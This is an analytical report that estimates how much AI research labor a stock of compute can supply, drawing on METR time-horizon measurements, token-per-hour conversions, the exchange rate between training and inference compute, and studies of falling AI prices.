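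How the agents work together matters too. Fortune (2025) describes a study by Google researchers that tested agents on financial analysis. A group with a coordinator did 80% better than a single agent, and a group without a coordinator did 57% better. Developers now often assign each agent a fixed role by hand, but Epoch AI's *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* predicts that they will train models to coordinate on their own. If that works, later groups of agents will perform better than current results suggest.

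Noah Smith, who published Naam's essay on his blog with a preface, is unsure how much the limits on swarms matter while the underlying models keep improving steadily. He says many people credit a large swarm with OpenAI's solution of the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow.

Park and colleagues found that communication between agents helps most when there is plenty of computing power and a clear measure of progress. Their teams beat the best known results at packing shapes into a small space and at compressing an image classifier, two tasks where every attempt is scored immediately. They report that agents working separately may do better without such a measure. A proof checker provides one for a mathematician, but nothing similar exists for a historian weighing two explanations of the same event.

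## Task tests: tokens per hour of human work

How many researcher-equivalents a stock of chips can supply depends on how much computation it takes to replace an hour of human work. In October 2025, Epoch AI compared three ways of estimating this: from the speed of human thought, from tasks that both people and models had done, and from the computing power of the brain.

### Three conversion rates

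People think at about 380 words a minute, or 22,800 words an hour. At three-quarters of a word per token, that is about 30,000 tokens an hour and 240,000 in an eight-hour day. Epoch AI used thinking speed because people think far more than they say or write. The conversion assumes that a model's token accomplishes as much as a token of human thought, which may be far from true.

Matched tasks avoid that assumption. GPT-5 uses 100,000 to 1 million tokens on each METR task that takes a human one hour. At that rate, eight hours of work would take 800,000 to 8 million tokens, which is 3 to 33 times the rate from thinking speed.

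The brain comparison is based on computation instead of words. If the brain performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second, it performs 3.6 × 10¹⁸ in an hour. A model that uses 200 billion FLOP per token, which is within Epoch AI's range for GPT-5, could process 18 million tokens with that much computation.

| Method | Tokens per hour of human work | Tokens per eight-hour day | FLOP per hour, at 200 billion per token |
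|---|---|---|---|
| Thinking speed | 30,000 | 240,000 | 6 × 10¹⁵ |
| Matched tasks (GPT-5) | 100,000 to 1 million | 800,000 to 8 million | 2 × 10¹⁶ to 2 × 10¹⁷ |
| Brain comparison | 18 million | 144 million | 3.6 × 10¹⁸ |

The highest rate is about 600 times the lowest, so any count of AI workers based on these rates varies by the same factor. The rates differ mainly because the methods count different things. Thinking speed covers only the words that pass through a person's mind, while the brain figure covers everything the brain does, including seeing and moving. Epoch AI warns that the number of operations in the brain is hard to determine. Even an exact figure would not show how much computation a model needs, since a pocket calculator multiplies large numbers with far less computing power than a brain. The brain figure also stays the same when models improve.

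Matched tasks are the best guide of the three because they involve real work by a real model. But they cover only tasks that the model can finish, and any error in the human times carries over into the result. If a task assumed to take a person an hour actually takes 30 minutes, the true number of tokens per human hour is twice the estimate.

### How METR measures time horizons

METR introduced the time horizon in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). Most of the paper's tasks come from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Each has clear instructions and a result that a program can score.

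METR pays skilled professionals, with about five years of experience on average, to finish the tasks as fast as they can, and takes the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts. For tasks without reliable times, it uses expert estimates or the times of people who tested the task. Each model attempts every task six times, within a limit on tokens and time.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the next step, which is to fit a logistic curve that predicts a model's success from the human time. One way to write such a curve is:

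p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

Here p is the probability of success on a task that takes a person time t. The 50% time horizon is h, because p equals one-half when t equals h. The exponent b describes how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Setting p to 0.8 and solving for t gives an 80% horizon of h / 4^(1/b), which is a quarter of the 50% horizon if b is 1.

GPT-5's 50% horizon was about 2 hours and 17 minutes, measured by how long tasks take people. Agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete. GPT-5's success rate varied widely among tasks of similar length. Among tasks that take a person 90 minutes to three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

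A task also counts as long only if the work is hard to split up. METR counts a thousand one-hour math problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times. A typical long task is debugging a complex system, where each fix reveals a new problem.

A longer horizon means that AI can do a larger share of tasks (f in the task models), but it does not measure how many tokens AI needs to do an hour of human work.

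### Horizons in 2026

Horizons doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025, and have since grown faster. Claude Opus 4.5, from late 2025, had a 50% horizon of about five hours. Claude Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later, had a horizon of about 12 hours. In January, Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, forecast that the best model would reach 24 hours by the end of 2026, with a one-in-five chance of more than 40. By March, she considered this forecast much too conservative (Cotra, 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*).

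The estimate for Opus 4.6 had a wide 95% interval, from 5.3 to 66 hours, because the model could do nearly all of METR's tasks and few long ones remained to test it. In May, METR added a warning that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

METR then added much longer tasks and published new results in November (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). According to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and horizons double every 3.6 months. At that pace, horizons grow about tenfold a year.

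The trend is more certain than the horizon of any one model. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalyzed the data with more realistic uncertainty about the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. But if METR's testers were consistently fast or slow, by as much as people typically differ, all horizons would shift by a factor of 2.3. Counting people's failed attempts, which METR leaves out, would raise the horizons by 28% to 47%.

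Measurement errors are most likely on the longest tasks. In the January 2026 version of the test, METR (2026) had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks longer than eight hours. On review, METR also judged at least 16% of the successes on these tasks illegitimate, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*. The choice of curve also affects the results. In a March note on its modeling assumptions, METR (2026) said that fixing one mistake had lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%.

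The time a task takes humans is also an uneven measure of its difficulty for AI. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, estimated the relationship from data on 228 tasks and 26 models, without assuming its shape, and found that difficulty barely rises between 2 and 30 minutes. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. For the same reason, a token rate measured on short tasks may not hold for long ones.

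### From test tasks to real work

METR's testers know as little about a task as a new employee or a freelancer would. A researcher who already knows the project would usually be faster, so replacing an hour of that person's time takes more tokens than the tests suggest.

Test tasks are also cleaner than most work. METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judged the whole result instead of running an automatic check. The November report therefore included tasks that need judgment. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, but METR's staff considered none of the evaluations useful. In another, models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). These tasks resemble choosing a research direction more than debugging does.

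OpenAI's records of its own research show how much results vary between tasks. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that agents succeeded on 79% of checks on training runs but failed about 75% of complex coding tasks for inference software. Without human help, they completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. Their 50% horizon on real work is therefore no more than a few hours, compared with about a week on METR's tasks.

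The gap is wider at higher success rates. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared internal data from OpenAI and Google with METR-style horizons that he predicted from models' scores on other tests. At 80% success, the predictions for the same models were 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. For the best models of September 2026, his prediction was 26.7 hours, or 133 times OpenAI's figure, which implies an internal horizon of about 12 minutes.

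Part of this gap may come from Naam's predictions, which did not use METR's measured horizons. Some internal tasks may also have been impossible for anyone, which would lower the success rate at every task length. Still, his comparison suggests that a laboratory that needs reliable results can delegate much less work to AI than the headline horizons imply.

### Tokens per workday

In May 2026, a disagreement about AI's future energy use depended on how many tokens it takes to replace an eight-hour workday. One participant estimated about 140 million, with a range from 40 million to 1,300 million. A critic estimated 7 to 30 million, based on records from SemiAnalysis, a chip-industry research firm. Its analysts used Claude Opus 4.7 to build charts and financial models, and eight hours' worth of such work cost very roughly $7 to $30, at about $1 per million tokens. The first participant then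 lowered their estimate to around 10 million, but allowed for up to 100 million on harder work.

Even the lower range is about 0.9 to 3.8 million tokens an hour, more than GPT-5 used on most of METR's one-hour tasks. Much of the difference may come from text that the model reads more than once. Each time an agent takes a step, its software sends the model the whole session so far. If every step adds c tokens, a session of n steps has a total input of:

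c × n(n + 1)/2

At 1,000 tokens per step, a session of 100 steps is 100,000 tokens long, but its total input across all steps is about 5 million tokens. Doubling the number of steps raises the total input to about 20 million. Total input can therefore grow with the square of the session's length, even if the agent works at a steady pace.

Providers avoid most of this repeated work by caching, or storing, the results of processing earlier text. According to *Agentic-imodels* (2026), a paper on agents that develop data analysis tools, Anthropic and OpenAI charge about a tenth as much for a cached token as for a new input token.

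About 90% of the input in SemiAnalysis's records was cached, and the model read about 300 tokens for each one it wrote. A workday of 15 million tokens would then consist of roughly:

| Type of token | Tokens per workday |
|---|---|
| Cached input | 13.5 million |
| New input | 1.5 million |
| Output | 50,000 |

Without the cached input, the model processes about 190,000 tokens an hour, which is within GPT-5's range. The output alone is a fifth of the 240,000 tokens that a person thinks in a day. The same workday therefore counts as 15 million tokens with cached input, 1.5 million without it, or 50,000 if only output is counted.

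At 200 billion FLOP per token, counting every token gives about 4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per hour of human work, and leaving out cached input gives about 4 × 10¹⁶. The true figure is probably in between, because cached text still takes up memory and the model still uses it when processing new tokens. Epoch AI's range for GPT-5 has the same ambiguity, since Epoch AI priced all the tokens as output.

### Research tasks

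Token counts for research come mostly from machine learning. *AIM* (2026) compares systems that automate this research. On one task, the AIM system called its model about 1,740 times in each run, reading 370 million tokens (about 213,000 per call) and writing 1 million. A competing system, Arbor, read 19 million tokens on the same task. Converting these totals into tokens per human hour would require timing people on the task.

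Data from other fields usually cover time instead of tokens. *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?* (2025) compared agents and people on the same tasks from a range of occupations. Where both succeeded, agents took 88% less time, making them about eight times as fast. An hour of an agent's running time can therefore replace several hours of human work, or none if the agent fails.

We know of no good estimate of tokens per human hour for laboratory biology, chemistry or history, so applying the software rate to them is a guess.

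### Other problems with counting tokens

A large model uses more computation per token than a small one. But a better model may need fewer tokens, so a model with cheaper tokens is not always cheaper to use. It may need more attempts, more time or more human review, as OpenAI's *A scorecard for the AI age* (2026) points out.

Models also differ in how much reasoning they write out. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* tested GPT-6 Astra on short problems without letting it write any reasoning. Its 50% horizon, the length of problem it solves half the time, was probably 15 to 40 minutes of human work. On such problems, a model that answers directly might write a few dozen tokens where an older one wrote thousands.

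Harder tasks usually take more tokens, and the number is difficult to predict. In *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (2026), coding agents used about 1,200 times as many tokens as a typical chat, with large differences between problems. Runs that used more tokens were not more successful. This is consistent with UK AISI's finding that a larger token budget makes a model more capable, because agents use more tokens on problems that are hard for them and also fail on those more often. But the gains shrink as the budget grows. *The Cost of Dynamic Reasoning* (Kim, Shin and colleagues, 2025) found rapidly diminishing returns to extra computation in agents based on older Llama models.

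Failed attempts also use tokens. If each attempt takes N tokens and succeeds with probability p, a success takes N/p tokens on average, so a 50% success rate doubles the tokens needed. This assumes that someone can recognize a success and that every attempt has the same chance of succeeding. The second assumption doesn't hold for GPT-5 on METR's tasks, because it failed about a third of the tasks near its horizon every time. More attempts at those tasks would have used more tokens without completing any of them.

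### A better test for scientific work

A test for science should measure how much computation replaces an hour of a researcher's time, with failures and supervision included:

compute per human-equivalent hour = computation used in all attempts ÷ (human hours replaced − human hours spent supervising)

Suppose agents attempt 100 tasks that would each take a researcher eight hours, and experts accept 60 of the results. The agents have replaced 480 hours of work. If researchers spent 80 hours giving instructions and checking results, the net saving is 400 hours. If all 100 attempts used a total of 10²⁰ FLOP, they used 2.5 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per hour saved. If every attempt used the same amount of compute, counting only the successful attempts and ignoring supervision would halve this figure.

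The tasks should come from real projects in several fields, and include choosing a question and interpreting an unclear result. The people who set the human times should know the field and the project. Since automatic scoring favors tasks with a checkable answer, experts should judge the results without knowing whether a person or a model produced them. Epoch AI took a step in this direction when it tested models on real tasks from its own work, using its employee standard (Hong 2026, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*). Even the two models with the highest scores on its index of AI capabilities fell short of that standard.

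The test should also show how results improve as spending rises, because a single score doesn't show whether more computation would have helped. In July, METR (2026) proposed an "expenditure horizon", which measures work in money instead of time, so it can include the computing cost of experiments, a large part of the cost of research on leading AI models. For chemistry, the equivalent would be the cost of materials and instruments. The method works best when more labor brings steady improvement, so it is better suited to making a program faster than to waiting for a rare discovery. It also covers only agents that work alone.

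METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot experiment on people working with AI. METR randomly assigned participants to use either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5, and gave them eight hours of working time to speed up a program that trains a model. Participants with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what those with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, so the newer model made them about 1.8 times as fast. To measure how much research labor AI replaces, such an experiment would also need a group that works without AI.

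## Scaling experiments: training compute against inference compute

A laboratory with a fixed stock of chips can use them to train a better model or to run its current one, either as more copies or for longer on each task. Running the current model supplies research labor immediately, while training supplies none until the new model is ready. The new model may then do the same work with less compute, or do work the old one could not. The number of researcher-equivalents the chips can supply therefore depends on how well training compute and inference compute can substitute for each other.

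### What a training run could produce instead

Running a model takes about two operations per parameter for each token. Training takes about six for each token of training text. Two of these are for a forward pass, in which the model processes the text as it would in ordinary use, and four are for a backward pass, which works out how to adjust each parameter. Training a model with N parameters on D tokens therefore takes about 6ND operations. If the laboratory spent the same computation on running an existing model of the same size, it would get:

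6ND ÷ 2N = 3D tokens

The size of the model cancels out, so only the amount of training text matters. If a model trains on 30 trillion tokens, the laboratory could use the same compute to process 90 trillion tokens at inference. At 1 million tokens per hour of human work, the top of Epoch AI's range for GPT-5, that is 90 million hours, or 45,000 researcher-years. A three-month training run would therefore use compute that could do the work of 180,000 full-time researchers over the same period. At 100,000 tokens per hour, the labor estimates are ten times as large.

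The factor of three applies to pre-training, in which a model learns to predict text. Developers then usually add reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems and training strengthens whatever led to success. This takes more compute per token because the model must also generate its attempts. *Learning-Zone Energy* (2026), a paper on making such training more efficient, counts ten operations per parameter for each token, four of them for inference. A reinforcement learning run on D tokens therefore uses as much compute as generating 5D tokens.

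Both results assume that chips do useful work at the same rate in training and inference, but the rates usually differ. During pre-training, a chip can process all the tokens of a passage at once. When a model writes, it has to finish each token before starting the next, and the chip spends much of its time waiting for data. *Inference economics of language models* (Erdil, 2025) models how memory, network links and delays limit the speed of writing, and finds that providers can produce output faster only at a higher cost per token.

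To estimate training costs, Epoch AI assumes that chips reach 15% to 35% of peak performance in pre-training and 5% to 20% in reinforcement learning, where the figure is lower because so much of the work is inference. At the midpoints of these ranges, a chip does half as much useful work in inference as in pre-training, so the 45,000 researcher-years become 22,500. Combining the extremes gives a range of about 6,400 to 60,000.

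### Early experiments

*Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (Jones, 2021) reported the first careful measurement of the exchange rate between training and inference compute. Jones trained about 200 models to play Hex, a game in which two players race to connect opposite sides of a board. The models also searched through possible moves during play, so he could vary training compute and inference compute separately. For each tenfold increase in training compute, a model needed about a fifteenth as much search to play equally well, until it needed almost no search.

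Andy Jones had expected play to take much less compute than training, so he was surprised that one could replace the other at a nearly equal rate. He explains that this is possible because a search only has to find a good move in the current position, while training has to prepare the model for every position that could come up.

Villalobos and Atkinson extended the comparison to language models in a 2023 study for Epoch AI. Their rule of thumb was that a given technique can cut one kind of compute about tenfold if the other increases somewhat more than tenfold. The main exception was work that is easy to check, such as a program that has to pass automatic tests, because a model can write thousands of versions and keep one that works. According to the summary in Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training*, repeated sampling on such work could substitute for up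 to a 1,000-fold increase in training compute, using a million times as much inference compute. When the work was hard to check, it could substitute for only a tenfold increase, using about 28 times as much inference compute.

Snell, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally*, tested the exchange on high-school competition mathematics. They gave extra inference compute to a version of Google's PaLM 2 and compared it with a model that had about 14 times as many parameters but answered each question only once. To make the comparison fair, both models had to use the same total compute over their lifetimes. If the larger model has M times as many parameters, and R is the number of tokens a model produces in use divided by the number it was trained on, the smaller model can multiply its inference compute by:

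M + 3(M − 1)/R

The 3 is the same factor as in the 3D tokens. With M at 14, a lightly used model (R = 0.16) can use about 258 times as much compute on each question, while a heavily used one (R = 22) can use about 16 times as much. The difference arises because the heavily used model's savings in training compute are spread over many more questions.

The smaller model generally did better on easy and medium questions, or when R was low. On the hardest questions, extra inference compute helped very little, and the larger model was the better use of compute. Snell and colleagues concluded that the two kinds of compute are not interchangeable one for one. *Can 1B LLM Surpass 405B LLM?* (2025) later found that inference compute could make up for an even larger difference in model size on similar problems. With the best search method, a model with 1 billion parameters beat one with 405 billion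 on a standard mathematics test, though the best method depended on the difficulty of the problem and on the program that scored the attempts.

### Measurements on recent models

Modern reasoning models write out long chains of thought before they answer, so inference compute can be varied simply by letting them think for longer. Ruiloba Portilla (2026), in *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, compared published scores of models with different amounts of training. To score 70% on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science questions, models trained with about 10²⁵ FLOP needed 111,300 tokens, and models trained with a tenth as much needed 1.6 million. That is 14 times as many tokens. (Ruiloba Portilla gives the difference as 1.4 orders of magnitude, which would be 25-fold, but the token counts do not support this.)

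Computation probably increases by less than the number of tokens, because a model with less training compute is usually smaller and uses fewer operations per token. Under Chinchilla, the standard rule for pre-training, a developer with a tenth of the compute should make the model about 3.2 times smaller. Fourteen times as many tokens would then take only about 4.6 times as much computation. This adjustment is rough, since many developers depart from the rule. The underlying data also come from whatever models companies happened to release, and newer models may do better for reasons other than training compute.

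OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b allow a cleaner comparison. OpenAI released them on the same day and used about nine times as much compute to train the larger one. The larger model scored higher at every length of reasoning. It also gained about five times as much from each additional token on SciCode, a test of scientific programming, but the smaller model gained more on tau2-bench, a test of using tools in customer service. Ruiloba Portilla found that larger models tend to gain more from each additional token on harder tests, which agrees with the PaLM 2 results. In every period he examined, scores stopped rising beyond some number of tokens, although that number has generally grown.

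These studies take the trained models as given, but a developer who knows that a model will make many attempts at each problem can also train it differently. *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* (Roberts, Cho and colleagues, 2026) fitted equations to 106 small models to find the best combination of model size, amount of training text and number of attempts. The best models were much smaller than the Chinchilla rule recommends and trained on much more text, and the advantage remained when the researchers trained such models. Halving a model's size and doubling its training text leaves the estimated training compute (6ND) unchanged but lets the laboratory run about twice as many copies.

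All of these models had fewer than a billion parameters, and the tests were simple. A model succeeded if at least one of several attempts was correct, so the result applies best to tasks where someone can recognize a correct answer. For research that is hard to check, a larger model that is more often right the first time may be worth the extra inference compute.

### The optimal split

In *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training*, Ege Erdil uses the exchange rate between training and inference compute to calculate how much compute should go to training. Suppose a company uses 1 unit of compute for training and 100 for inference, and ten times as much training would let it do the same work with a tenth of the inference. Using 10 units for each would then cut its total from 101 to 20.

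More generally, suppose that a tenfold increase in training compute reduces the inference needed by a factor of 10^x. Raising training by 1% then saves about x% of inference. At the cheapest split, the extra cost equals the saving, so training compute is x times inference compute, and:

share of compute for training = x / (1 + x)

Applying this to the measured exchange rates gives:

| Evidence | Inference compute saved by ten times as much training | Best share for training |
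|---|---|---|
| Andy Jones, Hex | 15-fold | 54% |
| Villalobos and Atkinson, expensive checking | 28-fold | 59% |
| Villalobos and Atkinson, cheap checking | 100-fold | 67% |
| Ruiloba Portilla, counting tokens | 14-fold | 54% |
| Ruiloba Portilla, adjusted for model size | 4.6-fold | 40% |

The exchange rates differ by a factor of more than 20, but the best share for training is always between 40% and 67%. The best split would give one use ten times as much compute as the other only if x were about 10 or 0.1, far outside the measured range. OpenAI's 2025 split, with about 44% for inference, is consistent with these results, though much of the rest went to experiments rather than to training the models it released.

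The argument fails if a company can no longer reduce inference compute by using more training compute. For example, it may already have made its models as small as it can and still spend most of its compute running them. Epoch AI notes other simplifications. Companies do not know in advance how much people will use a model, and compute bought later, when the model is in use, is cheaper than compute bought for training. The rule also minimizes the cost of a fixed amount of work at a fixed quality, so it does not measure how much a more capable model is worth to a laboratory.

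### Does reinforcement learning mainly buy longer reasoning?

The exchange rates above come mostly from pre-training. Since late 2024, much of the progress in reasoning has come from reinforcement learning, and Toby Ord argues that these gains are more expensive. A company pays for training once, but if the training works by making the model think for longer, the company also pays more each time someone uses the model.

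In *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling*, Ord (2025) compared Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7, a reasoning model, with the earlier model he assumes it was built from. The reasoning model scored 34 percentage points higher on difficult mathematics problems. If it had written no more tokens than the earlier model, the gain would have been 6 points. The other 28 points, or 82% of the gain, came from reasoning up to 30 times as long. Longer reasoning accounted for 63% of the gain on GPQA Diamond and 92% on a mock AIME, a mathematics competition.

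Ord also estimated how much performance improves as reinforcement learning compute grows, using charts that OpenAI published for its first reasoning model, o1. According to Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026), 100 times as much inference compute raised o1's score on the AIME from about 20% to 80%, while 100 times as much reinforcement learning compute raised it only from about 33% to 66%. At that rate, matching the gain from 100 times as much inference compute would take 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning compute.

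Epoch AI accepts that reinforcement learning works largely by making longer reasoning useful, but disputes that the cost is lasting. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million tokens to solve roughly 27% of the problems in FrontierMath, a test of advanced mathematics. In December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million to match that. Its tokens were more expensive, so the total cost fell only about threefold. Across tests, Epoch AI estimates very roughly that the cost of a given capability falls five- to tenfold a year, including the effect of cheaper hardware. It also considers the estimate of 10,000 weak, because OpenAI left the numbers off the horizontal axes of its charts and training methods have since improved.

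Experiments on programming contests support parts of both arguments. Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Reasoning Tokens via RL and Parallel Thinking*, tracked a model from the Chinese company ByteDance through reinforcement learning. The model wrote more as training went on, and its accuracy rose in proportion to the logarithm of the number of tokens. This is the pattern that Ord describes, in which each further gain requires multiplying the amount of reasoning. But better training can also increase what a model achieves with the same amount of reasoning. When the model was first trained to judge whether solutions were correct, it later solved 38% of the problems instead of 33%, using a similar number of tokens (about 70,000 per problem).

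Developers can also train models to use fewer tokens when they reason. In *On the Token Value Inequality in Efficient Reasoning* (2026), reinforcement learning that rewarded brevity cut a small model's reasoning from about 3,700 tokens to between 1,600 and 2,000 while preserving its accuracy. *Ring-Zero* (2026) describes a trillion-parameter model, also trained by reinforcement learning, that used less than half as many tokens as four other models on AIME problems that all five solved. In the translation experiments of *The Price of Reasoning* (2026), when models reasoned, those that had not been trained to do so wrote 2.5 to 3.3 times as many tokens as those that had. Even so, reasoning improved the translations too little to justify its cost.

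Ord's calculation describes how one early reasoning model beat its predecessor, while the later results concern how little compute models need to match what earlier ones did. A laboratory that always wants the best performance may keep using long reasoning, even as matching last year's performance takes much less compute. For a fixed set of research tasks, the evidence favors Epoch AI's view, since the number of tokens needed has fallen quickly. How far it can fall is less clear. Epoch AI also warns that small models trained to imitate larger ones tend to be brittle, and that tests may exaggerate their abilities.

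### The effect on the number of researcher-equivalents

If a model needs 100 times as much inference compute for each task, the same chips can run only a hundredth as many copies. *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* (Ord, 2025) uses this example to argue that the first AI systems to reach a given level may have a smaller immediate effect than earlier estimates suggested.

In the programming experiments, reinforcement learning on long answers became too slow, with a single training step taking about four hours on 256 chips. Zhang and colleagues therefore let the model work on each problem in 16 parallel threads, checking and revising its solutions for up to 16 rounds. With one final answer, the model then did as well as it had when a perfect judge picked the best of 16 attempts. This took 7.6 million tokens per problem, around 100 times as many as a single attempt. With the same compute,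 a laboratory using this method could solve harder problems but work on only about a hundredth as many at a time.

A model can use more compute per task without using more per hour of equivalent human work. *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"*, by the AI safety organization Redwood Research, points out that models also use more compute when they take on longer tasks. If a task that takes a person ten hours needs ten times as many tokens as a one-hour task, the compute per human-equivalent hour is unchanged, so a given amount of compute still supplies the same number of researcher-equivalents. That number falls only when the model needs more compute for the same amount of human work. Redwood Research suggests that in areas where results are easy to check, doubling the length of task a model can complete might take eight times as much compute, which is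 four times as much per hour of human work. It suspects that most progress in 2025 did not depend on this kind of increase, but it illustrates the argument with invented data.

Growth in inference compute adds less research labor if laboratories also use more compute for each hour of work. If inference compute grows 3.3-fold a year but thinking time per hour of work doubles every year, researcher-equivalents grow only 1.65-fold a year. Laboratories can limit this loss by using the extra compute only on their hardest work. Using 100 times the usual compute on the hardest 1% of work would roughly double the total compute needed, so the same compute would supply about half as many researcher-equivalents, compared with 99% fewer if all work got 100 times the compute.

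Better training has the opposite effect. In *Train once, deploy many* (2025), Erdil and Besiroglu argue that doubling compute more than doubles what AI can produce, because a company trains a model once and every copy benefits. If a laboratory doubles both its training and its inference compute, and the extra training halves the inference compute needed for each task, it can do four times as much work. At the lower exchange rate, which adjusts for model size, it can do 3.2 times as much. With compute growing 2.5-fold a year, researcher-equivalents would grow between 4.6-fold and 6.3-fold a year.

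Such growth could last only as long as the trade-off does. In Hex, the trade-off ended when there was no search left to remove. A model that writes software cannot use fewer tokens than the finished program contains, however well it is trained. The calculation also covers only tasks that models can already do, and a laboratory may prefer to use its extra compute to train models to do new ones.

The best use of extra compute depends on what limits the research. If the tasks left to people are the bottleneck, a laboratory should spend the compute on longer thinking or better training, provided that either lets AI take over another task. Once AI can do nearly everything the laboratory needs, running more copies becomes more valuable.

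## Price records: the falling cost of AI work

Most laboratories pay an AI company for each token rather than owning the chips that run their AI models. If the cost of an hour's worth of AI work halves, the same budget buys twice as many researcher-equivalents. Price records are therefore another way to measure how fast AI labor can grow, but the result depends heavily on which price one uses.

### Three prices

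AI companies post a price per million tokens for each model and usually change it little after release. The price at fixed capability is the lowest cost of reaching a given level of performance, so it falls whenever a cheaper model matches an older one. The price per completed task also depends on how many tokens the model uses.

Suppose last year's best model, A, cost $10 per million tokens and used 10,000 tokens per task. This year A costs the same, but a new model, B, does the same tasks equally well for $2 per million tokens and uses 5,000 tokens per task. The best new model, C, can do harder tasks. It costs $10 per million tokens and uses 100,000 tokens per task.

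| Price | Last year | This year | Change in what a fixed budget buys |
|---|---|---|---|
| Per million tokens, model A | $10 | $10 | None |
| Per million tokens, at A's capability | $10 | $2 | 5 times as much |
| Per task, at A's capability | $0.10 | $0.01 | 10 times as much |
| Per task, best model available | $0.10 | $1 | A tenth as much |

GPT-5.2's list price was 4.5 times that of Google's Gemini 3 Flash, but running GPT-5.2 on a varied set of tasks cost 19% less in total because it used far fewer tokens.

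### The cost of reaching a given score

Emberson and Roodman (2026) measured the price per task at fixed capability in *The plunging price of thought*, a report for Epoch AI. They used five benchmarks covering mathematics, science and games of skill such as chess. They found the cheapest way to reach each of a range of scores at different dates since 2023, across all models, reasoning settings and token budgets. The cost of reaching a given score fell by about 47% a quarter. At that rate, the cost after a year is about 8% (0.53⁴) of what it was, a 13-fold fall.

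Roodman and Bye's summary *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (2026) gives an example from GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science questions. In January 2025, a model in OpenAI's o3 series could score 75% at an average cost of $0.30 per question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna did as well for $0.0004 per question, a 725-fold fall. That is about 80-fold a year, which is far from typical.

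Costs fell 16- to 19-fold a year on mathematics and 7- to 10-fold on game-based puzzles. The cost of a given level of performance fell 75-fold a year when models had only recently reached it, and 4.7-fold a year two years later. Roodman and Bye suggest that companies can briefly charge a premium for a new capability, until competition and better technology bring the price down.

Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, used a similar method on prices from April 2024 to November 2025 and found a five- to tenfold fall per year. Their data for software engineering were too sparse to establish that there was any fall. Epoch AI had earlier estimated a fall of 9-fold to 900-fold per year, depending on the level of performance. That estimate used prices per token, which makes reasoning models look cheaper than they are because they generate so many tokens.

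All these figures come from tests with checkable answers. The cost of research, with failed attempts and supervision included, may fall much more slowly.

### A price index for tokens

In *The Price of Intelligence*, Zhu (2026) tracked the list prices of individual AI models across the whole market from month to month, as statistical agencies often do for other products. Prices per token fell only 7% a year between January 2025 and July 2026. But this method misses most improvements, because a better model usually arrives as a new product at a similar price.

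Zhu therefore also built a hedonic index, which adjusts prices for quality. The data cover 21,024 posted prices for 3,208 models, and a capability score estimated from 64 benchmarks for those models with enough test results. The index comes from fitting this equation:

log of price = constant + β × capability + month effect

Here β measures how much more buyers pay for a more capable model, and the month effect measures how prices change when capability stays the same. By this second measure, prices fell 40% a year, or 0.51 log points (natural logarithm), with a wide 95% interval of 10% to 59%. At the 40% rate, a fixed budget would buy about 1.7 times as many tokens of the same quality each year.

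The whole decline came from better models. The average list price rose by 0.07 log points a year, but the rise in average capability was worth 0.58 log points a year at market prices, so the index fell by 0.51 log points a year. Half of the decline came in February and September 2025, when models such as DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5 nano entered the data. The index did not fall from January to July 2026.

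These figures replace the ones in the paper's August version, which gave declines of 0.10 and 0.73 log points a year. That version took its August 2026 prices from a different source, and the change of source caused part of the apparent fall. Zhu also withdrew the earlier finding that the price per completed task had stopped falling. That calculation had applied token counts from the summer of 2026, the only ones available, to every earlier month. Three versions of the per-task index now differ on whether the price rose or fell, and none gives a clear result.

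Zhu also checked whether models had seen benchmark questions during training, which would inflate their scores. Ten benchmarks link older models to newer ones on the capability scale. Zhu could test nine of them, and on six the results differed between models released in different years in a way that contamination could explain. Removing those six hardly changed the ranking of models, but it reduced the yearly price decline from 0.51 to 0.34 log points. With two other ways of handling errors in the capability scores, the decline fell from 0.75 to 0.35 and from 0.89 to 0.38. The index can change even when the ranking doesn't, because it depends on how far apart the models are and not only on their order.

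### Why the two studies disagree

A 13-fold fall is 2.56 log points, five times Zhu's main estimate of 0.51. Several differences between the studies contribute to this gap.

Emberson and Roodman measure the cost of answering a whole question, so their figure includes savings from models that need fewer tokens. A per-token price index leaves out these savings.

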